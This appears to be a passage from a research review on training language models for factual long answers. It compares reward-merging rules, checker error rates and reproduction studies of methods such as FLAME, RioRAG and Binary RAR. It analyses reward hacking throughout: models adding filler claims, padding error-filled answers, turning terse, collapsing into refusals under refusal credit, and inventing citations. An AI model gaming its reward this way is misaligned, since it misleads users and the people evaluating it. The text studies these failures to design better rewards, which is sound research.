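$$r=\begin{cases}s\,\exp\!\left[-k\left(\dfrac{\ell-\ell_0}{\tau}\right)^{m}\right] & \text{if } \ell>\ell_0\\[2mm] s & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here s is coverage, ℓ is the answer's length, $\ell_0$ is the length allowed without penalty, and k, τ and m set how fast the reward falls once ℓ exceeds $\ell_0$. The reward is coverage multiplied by a length factor. The length penalty discourages padding, but false statements do not lower the reward if the answer stays within the allowed length.

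Even so, RioRAG reduced hallucinations, meaning incorrect claims that no retrieved page supports. On RAGChecker, a collection of question-answering tests with retrieved documents, the hallucination rate was 20.9% with RioRAG, 27.8% with DPO and 37.0% for a model simply prompted with the pages. On LongFact, RioRAG's answers included 72.8% of the reference facts, compared with 62.8% for DPO. Without the length penalty, RioRAG's figure fell to 56.2%.

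Three things may explain the contrast with coverage alone in *From Refuse to Richness*. RioRAG's model can read the pages its checklist comes from, so the easiest way to earn reward is to use facts that have a source. Its length penalty also limits how much else the model adds. Finally, RAGChecker counts individual claims, whereas one bad sentence makes a whole answer fail under the support score.

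RioRAG depends heavily on the quality of its checklist. When Wang and colleagues built the checklist from full web pages without first extracting nuggets, LongFact recall dropped to 37.0%, below the prompted model's 49.6%. Mistakes in the pages also carry over to the checklist. If a page dates Curie's physics prize to 1905 instead of 1903, the model can be rewarded for repeating the error, and a check against the same page would not catch it.

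## What factuality training costs in helpfulness and which gains survive re-testing

The table collects the main published results for the methods described so far. Arrows run from the comparison model to the trained model.

| Source and method | Factuality | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, weighted sum | Precision on six test sets: 45.0% → 68.1% | Win rate against the starting model: 54.4% |
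| KLCF, weighted sum | Precision on LongWiki: 43.5% → 55.2% | Win rate against the base model: 94.6% |
| Prasad and colleagues, product, model used without probes | Unsupported claims: down 10% | Gemini preferred it to the original in 50.9% of pairs |
| Baichuan-M3, conditional penalty | Refuted claims: 4.68% → 2.45% | HealthBench score: 66.2 → 65.1 |
| *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Binary RAR, Qwen3-8B | Unsupported claims: 61.9% → 37.5% | AlpacaEval: 54.7% → 53.9% |
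| The same source, continuous claim score | Unsupported claims: 61.9% → 40.6% | AlpacaEval: 54.7% → 42.2% |
| Wu and colleagues, sentence-level rewards | Factual sentences: 74.9% → 81.6% | Against preference training, people preferred it in 30.5% of pairs and the rival in 24.5% |
| Huang and Chen, FactAlign, Gemma-2B | Precision: 77.4% → 79.6% | MT-Bench: 4.41 → 5.70 out of 10 |
| Gu and colleagues, Mask-DPO | Precision on biographies: 30.3% → 39.4% | No judge; correct facts per biography: 16.8 → 12.2 |
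| Tian and colleagues, FactTune, Llama-2-Chat | Wrong facts in biographies: 25.2% → 16.9% | GPT-4 found a Llama-1 version less conversational in 77.5% of 40 cases |
| Lin and colleagues, FLAME | Precision on biographies: 42.3% → 47.9% | Win rate against standard training: 51.2% |
| *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, F-DPO, Qwen3-8B | Held-out answers with low factuality grades: 42.4% → 8.4% | Judge's grade: 5.92 → 7.07 out of 10 |
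| *From Refuse to Richness*, three-part sum, Qwen3-4B | Fully supported answers: 21.4% → 27.3% | Rubric coverage: 45.9% → 49.9% |
| RioRAG, checklist with length penalty | Hallucinated claims: 37.0% → 20.9% | Reference facts included: 49.6% → 72.8% |

Helpfulness clearly fell in the rows where training rewarded only factuality (the continuous claim score, Mask-DPO and FactTune). For methods that also used a judge, preference pairs, a checklist or a strong enough KL penalty, the reported change was a small loss or a gain.

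The win rates can't be ranked because the opponents differ so much. FLAME's 51.2% win rate is against a model already trained on instruction-following preferences, which had won 72.9% of the time against the fine-tuned model it started from. KLCF's opponent was a base model.

### Why the measures of helpfulness disagree

Win rate, detail level and rubric coverage can also rank the same answers differently. Chen and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, with DeepSeek-V3, which does not. GPT-4o preferred R1's answers 55.0% of the time, although they contained fewer supported claims (27.0 against 30.7) and had lower precision (44.7% against 55.0%). A judge's preference can reflect structure, tone and how directly an answer addresses the question, which a claim count doesn't measure. The judge may also miss errors that a checker with search results would find.

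Detail level counts every supported claim equally, whereas coverage counts only points on the checklist. In *From Refuse to Richness*, required points make up 0.8 of the coverage score and optional points make up the other 0.2, but optional points count only if the answer includes every required point. Suppose a checklist about Marie Curie has five required points. A long biography that includes four of them and every optional point scores 0.64, while two sentences that include only the five required points score 0.80.

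This also happened in training. On questions about a supplied document, training with the three-part sum reduced DeepSeek's factual sentences from 18.4 to 13.7 per answer but raised coverage from 0.62 to 0.70. Someone who only counted statements would conclude that training had made the answers less informative.

Coverage does not measure whether an answer is pleasant to read. Ryu and colleagues' medical model, for example, was trained for coverage and wrote very long answers. A finding that training did not reduce helpfulness therefore applies only to the measure of helpfulness used.

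### Five methods rebuilt

In October 2026 Amatya and colleagues published the first independent attempt to reproduce several of these methods. They rebuilt FLAME, FactAlign, Chen and colleagues' weighted sum, and two methods designed for short questions, KnowRL and FAITH. KnowRL uses GRPO and rewards correct answers, refusals and factual reasoning. FAITH uses PPO and adds to each prompt an estimate of whether the model can answer correctly. Amatya and colleagues did not fully reproduce the results of any of the five methods.

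Researchers re-testing FLAME retrained Llama-2-70B. Their FLAME model's precision on biographies was 54.2%, above the published 47.9%. But the model with standard training also scored higher than in the original paper, 51.6% instead of 42.3%, so FLAME's advantage shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6. On FAVA, FLAME had no advantage.

Re-testing did not support the claim that FLAME does not reduce helpfulness. Its win rate against standard training was 37.7%, compared with the published 51.2%, and correcting for length raised it only to 38.6%. Much of the loss seems to have occurred before training on the factuality pairs. Against the same baseline, ordinary fine-tuning had a win rate of 26.1% and FLAME's fine-tuning 19.3%. In the original paper, FLAME's fine-tuning was slightly ahead.

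This is a serious warning, but differences from the original setup keep it from being a clean refutation. Amatya and colleagues had to use different reward models because Lin and colleagues never released theirs, and a different judge because OpenAI had retired the original. Their rebuilt fine-tuning stage also lacked the examples that trained the original model to grade answers, which could matter because FLAME uses the model's own grades to build its instruction-following pairs.

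On 190 prompts, FactAlign's released Llama-3-8B model made more supported claims per answer than its starting model (32.4, up from 30.5) and fewer unsupported ones (12.0, down from 14.7). But retraining Gemma-2B without the general preference data lowered F1@100 by 2.6 points, and the original paper had also found a slight drop without that data. The preference data may therefore account for much of the method's benefit, even though FactAlign is known for its sentence-level factuality labels.

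The re-run of the weighted-sum method was much smaller than the original. It ran for 400 steps, about a tenth of the published training, and updated only a LoRA adapter, a small add-on to the model. Precision on biographies rose from 35.8% to 36.9%, while supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. In the original, precision rose from 25.9% to 47.1%, and the number of supported claims also increased. The reward barely rose during the re-run, so the result shows only the effect of a small amount of training and can't be used to judge the method.

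KnowRL's accuracy gain on SimpleQA held up in re-testing, but the trained model gave fewer correct answers. On 500 questions, accuracy rose from 2.0% before training to 5.7% for the released model, close to the published figures. This measure excludes refusals, which rose from 10% to 93% of the questions, so the number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

### One benchmark for all five

Amatya and colleagues then trained every method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA adapters and scored them with VeriScore. The table gives results for 490 biography prompts. In the last two columns, a claim counts as correct only if it is supported and relevant to the prompt.

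| Training | Supported claims | Precision | Precision, relevant claims only | F1@20, relevant claims only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 0.291 |
| Weighted sum | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 0.036 |

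No method clearly beat the original model. FAITH has the highest precision because it learned to answer in about three words, down from the original model's 274. The weighted sum's gain of 0.017 in the last column is statistically significant when K, the target number of claims, is 20, but not when K is 23.

Every method except FactAlign started with supervised fine-tuning, and the factuality training that followed changed very little. The weighted sum's accuracy on TruthfulQA, for example, fell from 41.6% to 23.6% during fine-tuning and then only to 23.1% during GRPO. Fine-tuning accounts for nearly all of that loss, so it should not be attributed to the merging rule. The benchmark is also a weak test of the merging rules, because they had so little effect on the models in either direction.

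Filler claims appeared in 36% of the biographies from the weighted-sum model, and the reward rose with the number of filler claims in an answer. In an earlier run without the judge term, the model said it had no information about the garden designer Diego Suarez, then explained what garden designers do. That answer scored 0.93 on the precision term, far more than the 0.1 the judge's vote can add.

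The 36% figure does not show that the reward caused the filler, though. The share ranged from 36% to 46% among the methods that wrote long answers, so the weighted sum was at the low end. And because the weighted sum's reward counts supported claims, it will tend to rise with filler even if the model never learned to exploit this. The finding shows that the reward creates an incentive to add filler, but it does not establish that the model learned to do so in 400 steps of training.

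Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on Alpaca-Fact, a set of factual questions from AlpacaEval. The untrained model lost about as much as the others. One comparison reversed on Alpaca-Fact, where the weighted-sum model scored slightly above the untrained model before the removal (62.4% against 61.8%) and slightly below it afterward (47.1% against 49.1%).

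### How far to trust the checks

In the audit of 300 claims described earlier, two of the researchers judged the claims without seeing the automatic labels. They agreed on whether a claim was supported for 78% of the claims they could compare, and when they agreed, VeriScore matched their verdict 84% of the time. VeriScore's rejections were much less reliable than its acceptances, so it probably understates precision.

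The relevance filter has a similar bias. Where the two annotators agreed, they judged 99% of the claims it kept to be relevant, but only 55% of the claims it removed to be irrelevant. The drops of 4 to 15 points are therefore upper limits. If 45% of the removals were mistakes in every case, the real drops would be closer to 2 to 8 points.

Changing the evidence used to check answers had a larger effect than changing the method. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for every method that wrote long answers. FLAME and the weighted sum also moved from just below the untrained model to above it, and the difference was significant for the weighted sum. The check is noisy even when repeated unchanged, since two runs extracted identical lists of claims from fewer than half of the answers.

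Noise alone can't explain some of the published gains, which were much larger. But the study used one run per method, small adapters and shortened training, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from fragile methods rather than weaker training. The study does show that a developer with modest resources should not expect the published improvements, and should count relevant claims and refusals as well as measuring precision.

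### The continuous and binary rewards re-tested

In a second comparison, from May 2026, Luo and colleagues tested Chen and colleagues' weighted sum against Binary RAR on five Llama and Qwen models. They found almost no difference between the two rewards, but a large difference between models. The table gives averages for two of the models over five test sets, each with its own recall target. The last column shows Luo and colleagues' own method, before an optional second stage.

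| Model and measure | Starting model | Weighted sum | Binary RAR | Calibration-aware generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, F1 | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 |
| – precision | 62.9 | 63.0 | 62.6 | 70.4 |
| – recall | 67.7 | 80.6 | 81.0 | 79.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, F1 | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 69.1 |
| – precision | 60.2 | 60.3 | 62.7 | 70.8 |
| – recall | 79.4 | 78.0 | 76.2 | 73.1 |

Both rewards raised Llama's F1 by about 6.5 points, entirely because the models stated more supported claims. Precision did not change, so they made errors at the same rate as before. Part of the gain may have come from Llama learning to reason before answering, which Qwen3 already did.

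The Qwen3-8B result is harder to reconcile with *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, where Binary RAR raised the same model's precision on biographies from 23.8% to 54.2%. In the re-test, precision fell from 30.7% to 29.6%. The studies used different checkers and evidence, which could shift the scores but would hardly erase a 30-point gain. Differences in training are a more likely cause, because the original ablation showed that the result depends heavily on β.

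Luo and colleagues propose to leave the model free to explore uncertain ideas in its reasoning, and to restrict only what reaches the answer. Their method, calibration-aware generation, prepares its training data in three steps:

1. The model writes its reasoning and an answer as usual.
2. VeriScore checks each reasoning step, and the step gets the label "reliable" if the share of supported claims reaches a threshold, which they recommend setting at 0.4.
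3. GPT-5 rewrites the answer, keeping what rests on reliable steps and removing or softening the rest, without adding anything new.

The model then trains on all of this text, so it learns to write the labels itself and base its answer on them. No checker runs when it answers a user. On a sample of 1,000 answers, the rewriting alone raised precision from 67.8% to 79.8%.

The threshold has a simple interpretation. Suppose a correct statement is worth u to the reader and a wrong one costs v. Including a statement with probability p of being right pays off if

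$$p\,u-(1-p)\,v\ge 0,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad p\ge\frac{v}{u+v}$$

A threshold of 0.4 is lenient. It makes sense if a wrong statement does two thirds as much harm as a correct one does good. If an error in medical advice does nine times as much harm as a correct statement does good, the threshold should be 0.9. The best thresholds in the experiments, 0.4 to 0.5, maximise F1, which does not measure harm.

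On Qwen3-8B, the method raised precision by 10.6 points and lowered recall by 6.4. An optional second stage, in which a larger model guides the smaller one's word choices, recovered more than half of the lost recall and lowered precision by only 1.1 points. Both the labels and the filtering of answers seem necessary. On biographies, the full method raised Qwen3-14B's F1 from 43.5 to 54.7, but F1 reached only 48.1 without the labels and 46.5 with labels but unfiltered answers.

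Recall probably understates how much the answers lost. The final parts of Qwen3-8B's responses became 63% shorter, and recall excludes supported claims beyond a target number. With a target of 20, an answer that drops from 35 supported claims to 20 still has 100% recall. The main tests did not assess overall quality, so "helpfulness" in this study means recall. But in a smaller chat test, the new method did better on fluency and coherence in most cases.

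### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

Readers lose information only when a model deletes true claims, but the model often cannot distinguish these from false ones. If it deletes ten claims that each have a 60% chance of being false, it removes six errors and four facts on average. It could keep those facts if it could identify the errors.

Published claim counts give a rough idea of how well training makes this distinction. For each change below, the last column shows what share of the net drop in claims came from supported claims. If a model deleted claims at random, that share would equal the proportion of claims that were supported before training.

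| Change, per biography | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Supported share before | Supported share of the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary RAR, Qwen3-8B | 8.8 → 8.6 | 21.2 → 5.0 | 29% | 1% |
| Mask-DPO | 16.8 → 12.2 | 31.6 → 15.2 | 35% | 22% |
| FLAME's factuality pairs in place of instruction pairs | 24.6 → 19.8 | 35.0 → 23.9 | 41% | 30% |
| FLAME, rebuilt on Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 → 10.6 | 15.6 → 12.9 | 43% | 34% |
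| Weighted sum, rebuilt on Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 → 10.1 | 15.6 → 15.3 | 43% | 86% |

In its original experiment, Binary RAR removed errors while losing almost no correct claims. Mask-DPO and FLAME did better than deleting claims at random, but they lost a fair number of correct ones. The short re-run of the weighted sum lost correct claims and removed almost no errors. The trade-off between removing errors and keeping correct claims therefore depends on the training as well as on the model's knowledge.

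Even Binary RAR's result may be overstated, because some "unsupported" claims are true. If 35% of its checker's rejections were wrong, as VeriScore's were in the human audit, then nearly six of the 16 unsupported claims that disappeared from each biography were true. Those were probably obscure facts, which readers may want most from a long answer.

In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) let the user set the trade-off by requesting a level of confidence, such as 90%, in the prompt. To build training examples, they had Mistral-7B write a biography and GPT-4 split it into facts. Mistral then estimated the probability that each fact was true. They deleted facts one at a time, starting with the least probable, until the share of correct facts reached the requested level, and GPT-4 joined the remaining facts into fluent text. Repeating this for ten levels produced about 3,300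 training examples.

The table gives the share of biographies of 183 other people that met the requested precision.

| Method | 80% requested | 90% requested | 100% requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request in the prompt | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0% |
| Request, no training | 14.8% | 3.8% | 0% |
| Request, after training | 18.7% | 12.6% | 23.6% |

Asking an untrained model to be more accurate did not help. Training did, but it still gives only crude control over accuracy. A biography with no errors also satisfies a request for 80% or 90% precision, so a user who wants 90% would do better to ask for 100%, though most answers to that request still contain mistakes.

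Gong and colleagues also plotted precision against the number of facts in each answer. The trained model's curve lies above that of the untrained model with the same prompts, so the trained model states more facts at a precision of about 90%. However, the gap is small, and the curves come from one small model on one task.

These curves may also exaggerate the trade-off, because they count all facts, including wrong ones. A biography with 30 facts at 60% precision and one with 20 facts at 90% both contain 18 correct facts. The second looks a third less informative on the plot, but the 10 facts it lost were all errors. Plotting only correct facts would show where further gains in precision start to reduce their number.

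That point moves when the model has better information. Luo and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B retrieved documents when it wrote biographies, and its F1 rose from 39.9 to 84.4 with no factuality training. Their factuality training raised F1 to 49.7 without the documents and 86.5 with them. The documents let the model state details it would otherwise have to guess or leave out.

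## How the merging rule shapes gaming

Training moves a model towards its highest-reward answers, so scoring a few contrasting answers under each merging rule gives an idea of what a model would learn under that rule. The five invented answers below respond to "Who was Marie Curie?". S is the number of supported claims, T is the total number of claims, and q is the judge's score from 0 to 1.

| Answer | S | T | q |
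|---|---|---|---|
| A: detailed biography with one wrong date | 19 | 20 | 0.9 |
| B: solid, shorter biography | 12 | 12 | 0.7 |
| C: two correct sentences | 2 | 2 | 0.3 |
| D: true facts about radioactivity, not Curie | 30 | 30 | 0.2 |
| E: polished biography, mostly invented | 8 | 20 | 0.95 |

The next table assumes a perfect checker. The conditional penalty uses the curve from *Baichuan-M3*, with q as the task score. The sentence scores use Wu and colleagues' weights for factuality and relevance. They assume that each sentence makes one claim and that every sentence in D is irrelevant.

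| Rule | A | B | C | D | E | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision term, S/(T+1) | 0.905 | 0.923 | 0.667 | 0.968 | 0.381 | D |
| Precision term + 0.1q | 0.995 | 0.993 | 0.697 | 0.988 | 0.476 | A |
| The same + 0.1 log(1+S) | 1.294 | 1.250 | 0.807 | 1.331 | 0.696 | D |
| Product, P·q | 0.855 | 0.700 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.380 | A |
| Conditional penalty | 0.854 | 0.700 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.354 | A |
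| Hard gate on q | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | B |
| Cap at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | B |
| Error-free answers only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | B, C and D tie |
| Sentence scores | 15.0 | 9.6 | 1.6 | 6.0 | 4.0 | A |
| F-DPO's ranking | 5th | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | B |

Most readers would probably want A or B. The rules that choose neither, or can't separate B from C and D, either omit the judge or give it too little weight. F-DPO ranks the top of the list correctly, but it uses one label per answer, so it puts the mostly invented biography above the one with a single error.

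In the weighted sum, which answer scores highest depends on the weight w given to q. The off-topic answer scores highest when w is below 0.089, B when w is between 0.089 and 0.092, A when w is between 0.092 and about 10.5, and the fabrication when w is higher. The weight of 0.1 that Chen and colleagues chose would be only just high enough for A to score highest here. Their judge also gives only a yes-or-no result, so if A and B both beat the reference answer, B scores 1.023 and A scores 1.005.

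The fabrication scores higher than B once w exceeds about 2.2. This matters when the model rarely writes anything as good as A, because GRPO only compares the answers it has sampled. If the reward model's scores spread ten times as widely as q, the threshold is only about 0.22.

### The easiest gain under each rule

Adding a true claim raises the precision term whatever the claim is about. The increase, compared with that from correcting an error, is

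$$\text{extra true claim: }\frac{T-S+1}{(T+1)(T+2)},\qquad \text{correction: }\frac{1}{T+1}$$

In the detailed biography, a model would have to add 21 true claims to gain as much as it would by correcting the date. In the fabricated biography, adding two true claims gains more than correcting one error. Padding is therefore rewarded most in the worst answers, which have the most errors left to fix. At a weight of 0.1, the gain from 21 extra claims would also outweigh a drop of up to 0.47 in the judge's score.

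Training has produced filler, as in the answer about Leon Wildes, but the amount of filler alone does not show that a model has learned to game its reward. Amatya and colleagues tested this more directly by scoring every model's answers with every method's reward, adjusted for length. A model that had learned to exploit its reward should score higher on it than the other models do. Only FactAlign's reward and the weighted sum scored their own model's answers highest, and the weighted sum did so only because the other models' answers failed its format check. FLAME's reward rated the untrained model above FLAME's own. The models had therefore not learned to exploit their rewards very thoroughly, at least in these short training runs.

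Multiplying precision by the judge's score makes padding less attractive. One filler claim raises the detailed biography's precision by only 0.25%, so the total falls if the judge's score drops by more than that. In the fabricated biography, the same claim raises precision by 7%, so padding can raise the total even if the judge's score drops by several percent.

Under a hard gate, the easiest gain comes from saying less. If each claim has the same independent chance of being right, the expected rewards for answers with the lengths and judge scores of A, B and C are:

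| Chance that a claim is right | Like A: 20 claims, q = 0.9 | Like B: 12 claims, q = 0.7 | Like C: 2 claims, q = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

The two-sentence answer is the best choice when claims are less than about 92% reliable. If the rule rewards only error-free answers and ignores q, the two-sentence answer scores highest of those compared at any reliability below 100%, and an answer with no claims would score even higher.

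Explicit credit for refusing also encourages a model to decline questions. KnowRL gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. An attempt with probability p of being right earns 3p − 1 points on average, so it beats declining only if p exceeds two thirds. Amatya and colleagues found that their KnowRL runs collapsed into refusals whenever they used the released learning rate or skipped the initial fine-tuning stage.

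Once an answer contains one error, a cap removes the incentive to avoid more. At a cap of 0.5, the biography with one slip scores the same as the fabrication, and at 0.8 both would score higher than B. A model that is likely to make at least one mistake can then add any number of appealing fabrications without further penalty.

When the preference weight is high, the easiest way for a model to raise its reward is to write persuasively. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* tested the extreme case, in which the judge's score was the only reward, and found that hallucinations rose. An ordinary checklist can have a similar effect. *Baichuan-M3* reports that once its model met the common criteria, it started adding rarer clinical details for small gains, which raised the risk of hallucination.

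Sentence scores depend on how claims are divided into sentences. If the model joins the fabricated biography's twelve false claims into one sentence and keeps the eight true claims separate, the factuality reward rises from −2 to 3.5. The relevance reward stays at 6, so the total rises from 4.0 to 9.5, almost level with the solid biography, even though the claims are the same.

Length can be the easiest thing for a model to learn from preference pairs. If a developer pairs the five answers by precision alone, C is chosen over E, which teaches the model to prefer two claims over twenty. Chen and colleagues keep a pair only if the precisions differ by more than 0.1 and the chosen answer's length is within 10% of the rejected answer's. If length is proportional to the number of claims, only one of the ten possible pairs remains, with A chosen over E. That pair teaches the model the right preference,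 but the filter discards everything the other pairs could teach about relevance.

Researchers have observed some of these exploits in training, while others are still predictions from the formulas.

| Rule | Easiest exploit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sum with a low preference weight | Filler claims | Observed by Chen and colleagues and in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* |
| Sum with a high preference weight | Persuasive style | More hallucination observed with a judge's score alone; predicted for sums |
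| Product | Padding answers that contain many errors | Predicted |
| Hard gate or error-free answers only | Brevity | Observed with error-free rewards in *From Refuse to Richness*; predicted for a gate on q |
| Credit for refusing | Refusal | Observed by Amatya and colleagues |
| Cap | Further errors after the first | Predicted |
| Sentence scores | Splitting true sentences and merging false ones | Splitting observed in rewards for reasoning steps; both predicted for long answers |
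| Preference pairs | Shorter answers | Observed by Chen and colleagues |

Diluting errors with true statements is harder to classify than adding filler, because the errors have to stay in the answer. *Baichuan-M3* warns of dilution under a fixed penalty, but the lower medical scores in its ablation are more consistent with excessive caution than with dilution.

### What checker mistakes do to each rule

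If the checker wrongly rejects 3% of true claims at random, a fully true answer with 30 claims still averages 97% measured precision, but it passes a hard gate only about 40% of the time (0.97³⁰). The solid biography passes 69% of the time and the two-sentence answer 94%. The three answers would tie if the checker made no errors, but these errors favour the shortest one.

Even a small error rate in the gate can cancel the benefit of a better answer. If the model corrected the date in the detailed biography, a perfect gate would give it a reward of 0.9, compared with 0.7 for B. With a 3% false rejection rate, both answers have an expected reward of 0.49.

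An error rate of 3% on supported claims is optimistic for VeriScore. Amatya and colleagues' audit found that 3% of acceptances and 35% of rejections were wrong. If those rates apply to a model with a measured precision of 68%, then of every 100 claims, about 66 are supported and accepted, and 11 are supported but rejected. The checker would then reject about one in seven supported claims. For a model with a measured precision of 35%, as on biographies, it would reject about two in five.

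| True claims wrongly rejected | Average precision of a fully true answer | 2 claims pass a gate | 12 claims pass | 30 claims pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 97% | 94% | 69% | 40% |
| 15% | 85% | 72% | 14% | 0.8% |

Accepting false claims affects a gate less than rejecting true ones. If the checker accepts one false claim in ten, the fabricated biography gains about 0.06 on the precision term, but there is almost no chance that all twelve of its invented claims will pass a gate.

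Work on rewards for tasks with checkable answers, such as programming, offers a way to measure the damage. Let r* be 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one, and let the checker pass bad answers at rate ρ⁺ and reject good ones at rate ρ⁻. The average observed reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r]=\rho^{+}+J\,r^*,\qquad J=1-\rho^{+}-\rho^{-}$$

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) explains that subtracting the group's average removes ρ⁺ and leaves a signal scaled by J. In the model from *Rate or Fate?* (2026), noise mainly slows learning while J is positive, and learning reverses direction only when J falls below zero. The paper's experiments added artificial noise to programming tasks and found the boundary at J = 0, as predicted.

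For long answers, J falls as the number of claims grows. If a checker rejects 3% of true claims and accepts 10% of false ones, J is 0.87 for single claims. For a gate that must distinguish a fully true answer from one with a single false claim, J is 0.84 with two claims, 0.62 with twelve, and 0.36 with thirty. These values are all positive, so if every answer had the same length, the model should still learn, only more slowly.

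*Checking the Checkers* points out that a model can learn to trigger or avoid a checker's systematic errors but not its random ones. A gate that rejects an answer if any claim fails turns random errors on claims into a systematic penalty on long answers, because each extra claim adds another chance of a false rejection. The model can avoid this penalty by writing less. A precision score doesn't create the same penalty, because random rejections lower the average precision of short and long answers by the same proportion.

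Some checker errors are systematic from the start. *Baichuan-M3* reuses earlier verdicts for claims that look equivalent, which cuts outside searches by about 85%. The paper notes that the system may treat claims with slightly different doses as the same, so a wrong dose could receive the right dose's verdict. Its remedy relies partly on grouping similar claims, which could confuse the same doses again. The claim extractor used in training also found only 73% of the claims that GPT-5 extracted, and the checker couldn't penalize errors in claims the extractor missed. The final evaluation used GPT-5 to extract claims and ran fresh searches instead of reusing verdicts. The error rate still fell, so the model doesn't seem to have relied heavily on these gaps.

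*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* has a different gap because it finds its evidence by searching the web for the text of an existing answer to each prompt. That evidence is less likely to contradict statements on subjects the existing answer doesn't cover, although the biography results described earlier suggest that the model did not exploit this.

### What the defences leave open

A relevance test can stop the off-topic answer from winning, but how well it works depends on the formula. If irrelevant claims are removed from both S and T, filler doesn't affect the score, but if they are removed only from S, each one lowers it. Adding one irrelevant true claim to the detailed biography would then reduce its precision term from 19/21 to 19/22, a loss of 0.041. With a filter as unreliable as the one Amatya and colleagues tested, however, this penalty would often hit relevant claims. A judge's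 yes-or-no vote avoids this problem, but a model whose answer is already good enough to win the vote can add filler without penalty until the answer starts to lose.

Checklists say what an answer should contain, so off-topic facts, such as a list about radioactivity, earn nothing. Checklists still have two weaknesses. A judge that marks points only as covered or missing may give credit for a point that the answer gets wrong, and a fixed checklist becomes predictable. *Baichuan-M3* reports that the team's previous model responded to fixed checklists with wordiness, defensive stock phrases and invented details.

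Its new system adds criteria during training. A language model looks for hidden faults in high-scoring answers and drafts criteria against them, and medical experts review the drafts. The team uses a new criterion only if many answers violate it, and retires it once violations have almost disappeared. This should help against exploits that someone can recognize and describe, but a model could return to an old habit after the team retires the criterion against it.

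A minimum length blocks the shortest answers. *From Refuse to Richness* gives a fixed penalty to answers too short to judge, without calling the judge. Above the minimum, shorter answers still have an advantage, and a model can fill the space with general statements. Even with the minimum, the DeepSeek model trained on support alone covered less of the checklist than it did before training.

A KL penalty can hold back an exploit that the starting model rarely uses. Under the ideal optimum derived earlier for this penalty, the ratio between two answers' probabilities is

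$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\;e^{(r_1-r_2)/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model writes the solid biography 100 times as often as the off-topic answer. The precision term is 0.045 higher for the off-topic answer, so the solid biography stays more common only if β is above about 0.01.

With a perfect checker, the error-free rule gives the two-sentence answer no advantage over the solid biography, so any β preserves their original ratio. With 3% false rejections, the two-sentence answer has an expected advantage of 0.25. If it too started out 100 times rarer, β would have to exceed about 0.05 to keep it rarer. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* uses far lower values, 0.001 and 0.003. These may still work for a while in practice, because training can stop well short of the optimum. But checker mistakes seem to make the KL penalty less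 effective at keeping short answers rare, which the error-free rule relies on it to do. This may help explain the short answers that appeared at the weaker setting.

The same team also stopped training if the score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%. This limits the damage but doesn't change what the reward encourages, and training may stop late. The published model trained on VeriScore had already lost 23% on AlpacaEval.

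Saliency weights make errors in central statements count more. The off-topic answer contains no errors, so its penalty is zero whatever the weights are. The weights are also weak against dilution because, as described earlier, they don't measure a claim's importance to the question.

### When a fake citation is reward hacking

A model may invent a source because it hasn't learned of a real one, because training has rewarded answers that look well sourced, or both. Lack of knowledge explains why the citation is wrong, but not why the model generates one instead of stating that it has none.

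The weighted sum shows how they interact. Suppose a model is considering another claim, such as a citation, which has probability p of being right and would raise the judge's score by Δq. With a perfect checker, adding it increases the expected reward if

$$p>\frac{S}{T+1}-w\,(T+2)\,\Delta q$$

The model's knowledge determines p, and the reward determines the threshold p must exceed. If Δq is zero, a guess improves the detailed biography's score only if p is above 90%, but the fabricated one's if p is above 38%. When the threshold falls below zero, even a citation that is certain to be fake raises the total. For the detailed biography, this happens when w·Δq exceeds 0.041. At a weight of 0.1, the fake citation would have to raise the judge's score by 0.41, which is more than the scale allows. At a weight of 1, a rise of 0.05 is enough. Multiplying the scores offers little more protection,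 since the same rise would lift the total from 0.855 to 0.860. If the claim extractor skips references, a fake citation that raises the judge's score also raises the total under any rule that gives that score some weight.

The pre-registered study *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) looked for signs of this incentive in released models. It tested twelve open models on 900 questions about US federal case law, scientific papers and medicine. The twelve were successive training stages of three models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, from the base model through supervised fine-tuning and preference training to the final release. A third of the questions had well-known sources, a third had real but obscure ones, and a third had none.

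Naboulsi reasoned that if models fabricated sources only because they couldn't recall real ones, they should behave similarly on the obscure and unanswerable questions. If training rewarded plausible-looking sources, fabrication should rise most on the obscure questions, where the incentive to invent a source is strongest. Fabrication on those questions rose from 4.8% of answers for base models to 56.7% for final ones, but it rose about as much on questions with well-known sources. Repeating the analysis with three more models gave the same null result, with a slight tendency in the direction opposite to the prediction.

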